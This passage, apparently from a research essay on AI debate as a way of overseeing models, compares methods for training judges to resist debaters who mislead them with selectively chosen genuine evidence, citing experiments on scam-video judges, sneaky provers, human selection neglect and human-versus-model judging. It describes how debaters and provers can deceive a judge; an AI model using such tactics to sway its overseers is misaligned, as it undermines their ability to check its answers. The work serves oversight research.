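2. Train one debater on A and another on B.
3. Let the debater trained on A argue about the videos in B, and the debater trained on B argue about those in A.
4. Train the judge on all of these debates with the right answers, along with GPT-5.5's debates and some videos without a debate.
5. Train a final debater on all 5,290 videos and use it, with the judge, on new ones.

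In step 3, every debate is about a video that its debater has not trained on, as in real use. A small mismatch remains because the final debater trains on twice as many videos as the debaters that produced the judge's training debates.

The table compares this judge with the same model trained on the same videos but without debates. The figures are percentages from a test on 1,324 new videos. "Misled" means that an argument for the wrong answer, based on genuine evidence, overturned a correct verdict.

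| Model | Trained with debates | Accuracy | False alarms on harmless videos that resemble scams | Misled by one side | Misled when both sides argue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | No | 92.7 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | Yes | 93.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| GLM-4.1V, 9B | No | 92.9 | 5.9 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| GLM-4.1V, 9B | Yes | 94.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.2 |

Training with debates changed accuracy only slightly but made both models much harder to mislead. Training without debates made the Qwen model more accurate but easier to mislead than before training, when one-sided arguments misled it 8.5% of the time. Part of the drop in Qwen's false alarms came from greater caution about flagging scams, since the judge trained with debates also missed slightly more real ones.

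The test was fairly easy, however. GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading arguments for the test and similar ones for the training set, so the judge had already trained on this kind of argument, though not on these videos. The debaters learned by imitation, with no reward for winning, so their training did not push them to find the judge's weaknesses. The judge could also check every argument against the video's images and text. No comparison separates the effect of cross-fitting from the effect of training on debates in general.

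Cross-fitting is still a sensible precaution, and giving the prover and the verifier separate problems serves much the same purpose. Both make practice debates more like real ones, but they don't reduce the need for correct answers or prepare a judge for debaters that keep adapting to it.

### Human verdicts in place of answers

The on-policy loop can run without an answer key if the judge is retrained on the human verdict $h$ instead of the right answer $y$. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be scarce, so they suggested that models learn to predict people's verdicts and judge most of the debates. Developers could check such a model by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate. Michael and colleagues extended this into a plan where people keep supplying new verdicts as the debaters improve and the questions move into new fields.

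The objection of 2018 does not apply to this version, but the judge can now learn people's mistakes. Whenever the model's verdict $\hat{y}$ is wrong, either the model disagrees with the person or the person is wrong too. So

$$P(\hat{y} \neq y) \;\le\; P(\hat{y} \neq h) + P(h \neq y).$$

Retraining a judge model on human verdicts can reduce only its disagreement with the human judges. In Michael and colleagues' debates about stories, human judges were right 84% of the time. A model that disagreed with them on 5% of debates could be wrong on up to 21%, and nothing in further training on their verdicts would push its error rate below their 16%. Debaters trained to persuade the model might also find arguments that mislead people more often, which would raise that 16%.

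Even the 84% figure depended partly on known answers, because the judges learned the right answer after every debate so that they could improve. Michael and colleagues point out that such feedback may not be available in deployment. They also suggest that a model trained on true answers may learn to answer from its own memory and ignore the debate, and that training on human verdicts may discourage this because the people had only the debate to go on.

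### What each fix needs

| Fix | Correct answers | Access to the judge | Opponent during training | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random views | For all training questions | Weights | None | Skill with random evidence to chosen evidence |
| Retraining on the debaters' choices | For every question debated in training | Weights | The debaters themselves | Skill to new questions and to debaters that keep adapting |
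| Merlin-Arthur training | For all training questions | Weights | A hostile selector that searches at least as hard as later debaters | Resistance to new questions |
| Cross-fitted debates | For all training questions | Weights | Debaters trained on other questions | Skill to new questions and to debaters that keep adapting |
| Helpful and sneaky provers | To train the verifier and reward the prover | Weights | A prover stronger than the verifier, but not too much stronger | Robustness to new subjects |
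| Retraining a reward model in rounds | To sort solutions and to end each round | Weights | A prover that seeks only a high score | Robustness to new subjects and other attacks |
| Retraining on human verdicts | None | Weights | The current debaters | People's judgement to harder questions |
| A critic with a word limit, before a frozen judge | None for training, some for checking that the limit works | Verdicts only | A trained critic | The limit to questions whose flaws take longer to explain |

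Most of these fixes rely on transfer from questions with known answers to questions without, and the evidence for that transfer is thin. The Merlin-Arthur model in the legal test coped with unfamiliar material, but nobody had optimised debaters against it. The short-story debates did include optimised debaters, and the frozen judge coped with them, but the stories were of a kind it already knew. Real use would combine unfamiliar questions with debaters adapted to the judge, and Radhakrishnan's proposed test covers that combination. The experimenters need to know the answers but the judge doesn't, so researchers could run the test today on any subject with an answer key.

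### People overlook what they cannot see

A human judge has no weights to update. Irving and colleagues thought that practice or teaching might make people better judges, but nobody can give a person thousands of corrected debates each time the debaters change. People also have their own habits, one of which resembles the error of a random-view judge.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied how people form beliefs when someone else has filtered what they see, as when a news source passes on only the stories that fit its audience's views. A substantial fraction of the participants considered only the information in front of them. According to the working-paper version, they used the average of what they saw as their estimate of the overall average. A juror who reasoned this way about six clean exhibits from the factory's lawyer would conclude that none of the 200 inspection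 reports recorded a fault, when 60 did.

In a 2017 draft of the same paper, Enke reported that some participants corrected fully for the selection, while many gave exactly the answer that results from ignoring it. Haste alone doesn't explain the mistake. In a talk that year, *Complexity, Mental Frames, and Neglect*, Enke described a deliberately simple and transparent task in which many people still failed to allow for what they did not see. They calculated carefully and confidently, but from too narrow a view of the problem, which Enke attributed to the complexity of the situation.

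In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) ran an investment game in which people could learn from others' results. They found strong selection neglect, which did more damage when the other players were more sophisticated. This is presumably because skilled investors take on only the better projects, so the results that others see look even more favourable. A skilled consultant's choice of evidence could distort a judge's view in the same way, although the investors were not trying to mislead anyone.

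An opponent can help human judges by supplying what the other side left out. Human judges were right 74% of the time when they heard a single human consultant, compared with 84% in debates. Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the errors made with a consultant, the judge had been unable to extract the key evidence.

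### People and models before the same debates

Irving and colleagues also worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, however good the opposing argument was. The story debates could not test this because their judges had no strong views beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief. Their 507 participants considered unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as "mirror life". Each chose between two statements, then either followed a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy as a consultant, and then chose again.

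Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The comparison between the two methods is less certain than it appears, because the group that read debates happened to start ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The groups were also small, with about 92 and 80 people judging from the percentages, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily have arisen by chance.

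The results for models were mixed. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, just short of a significant change, and fell about as much with a consultant. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told the models to hold general beliefs about each topic, half of them false, debate significantly helped two of the five commercial models.

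The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast between people and models. The commercial models also started at 85% accuracy or more when nobody had given them false beliefs, so debate had less to correct. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people. The models had not been trained to judge these debates, so the experiment can't show whether retraining would have helped them. It does show that an untrained model may respond to a debate quite differently from the people it is supposed to replace.

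Carro and colleagues also tried two remedies that need neither correct answers nor retraining. The first was to have several people vote after a debate. Group votes were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Most of this accuracy came from the debates, since individuals in the same data were already right 61.3% of the time. The second, having people discuss the debate afterwards, did not improve accuracy.

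Voting works when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right with probability $p$, independently of each other, their majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

A majority vote of three independent judges raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8% if each judge is right 60% of the time, but lowers it from 40% to 35.2% if each is right 40% of the time. If selected evidence misleads most people in the same direction, adding more judges makes the verdict worse.

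Another remedy is to act only on confident verdicts. Counting only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised individual accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but these made up only 27.6% of the total. Confident judges also erred in the story debates, where those who were at least 95% sure were wrong 12% of the time.

### Telling the judge how debaters choose

Explaining the selection rule to the judge seems much simpler than any of these fixes. It requires no answer key or access to the judge's weights, and in the three-cell consultancy it would by itself correct the judge's probabilities.

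However, the judge has to use the information, and Enke's participants often didn't, even in a transparent task. The description also has to be exact, down to how the advocate chooses among several black cells. Debaters have no such fixed rule to disclose, because they choose whatever will persuade the judge. Once the judge starts to discount one kind of evidence, they will offer another, and the description will be out of date. Even with a perfect description, the judge would lack the evidence that nobody showed.

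Telling the judge facts that are fixed by the debate's rules is safer, because these facts stay true whatever the debaters learn. For example, a juror can know that there are 200 reports, that each lawyer read them all and chose three, and which lawyer chose which. That is enough for the juror to treat three clean reports from the factory's lawyer as weak evidence, and to ask why the opposing lawyer, who read the same 200 reports, found nothing worse to show.

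With a language model, developers can put such facts in the instructions. The image study recommends telling the judge exactly how the debate works and suggests that developers could train a judge by improving its instructions instead of its weights. Developers would still need questions with known answers to find out which instructions work, but they could do this with a model they can access only through a company's API. In ScamCourt, the instructions warn the judge that the debate is advocacy and that a genuine quotation may not support the conclusion drawn from it. The published comparisons don't separate the effect of this warning from the effect of the training.
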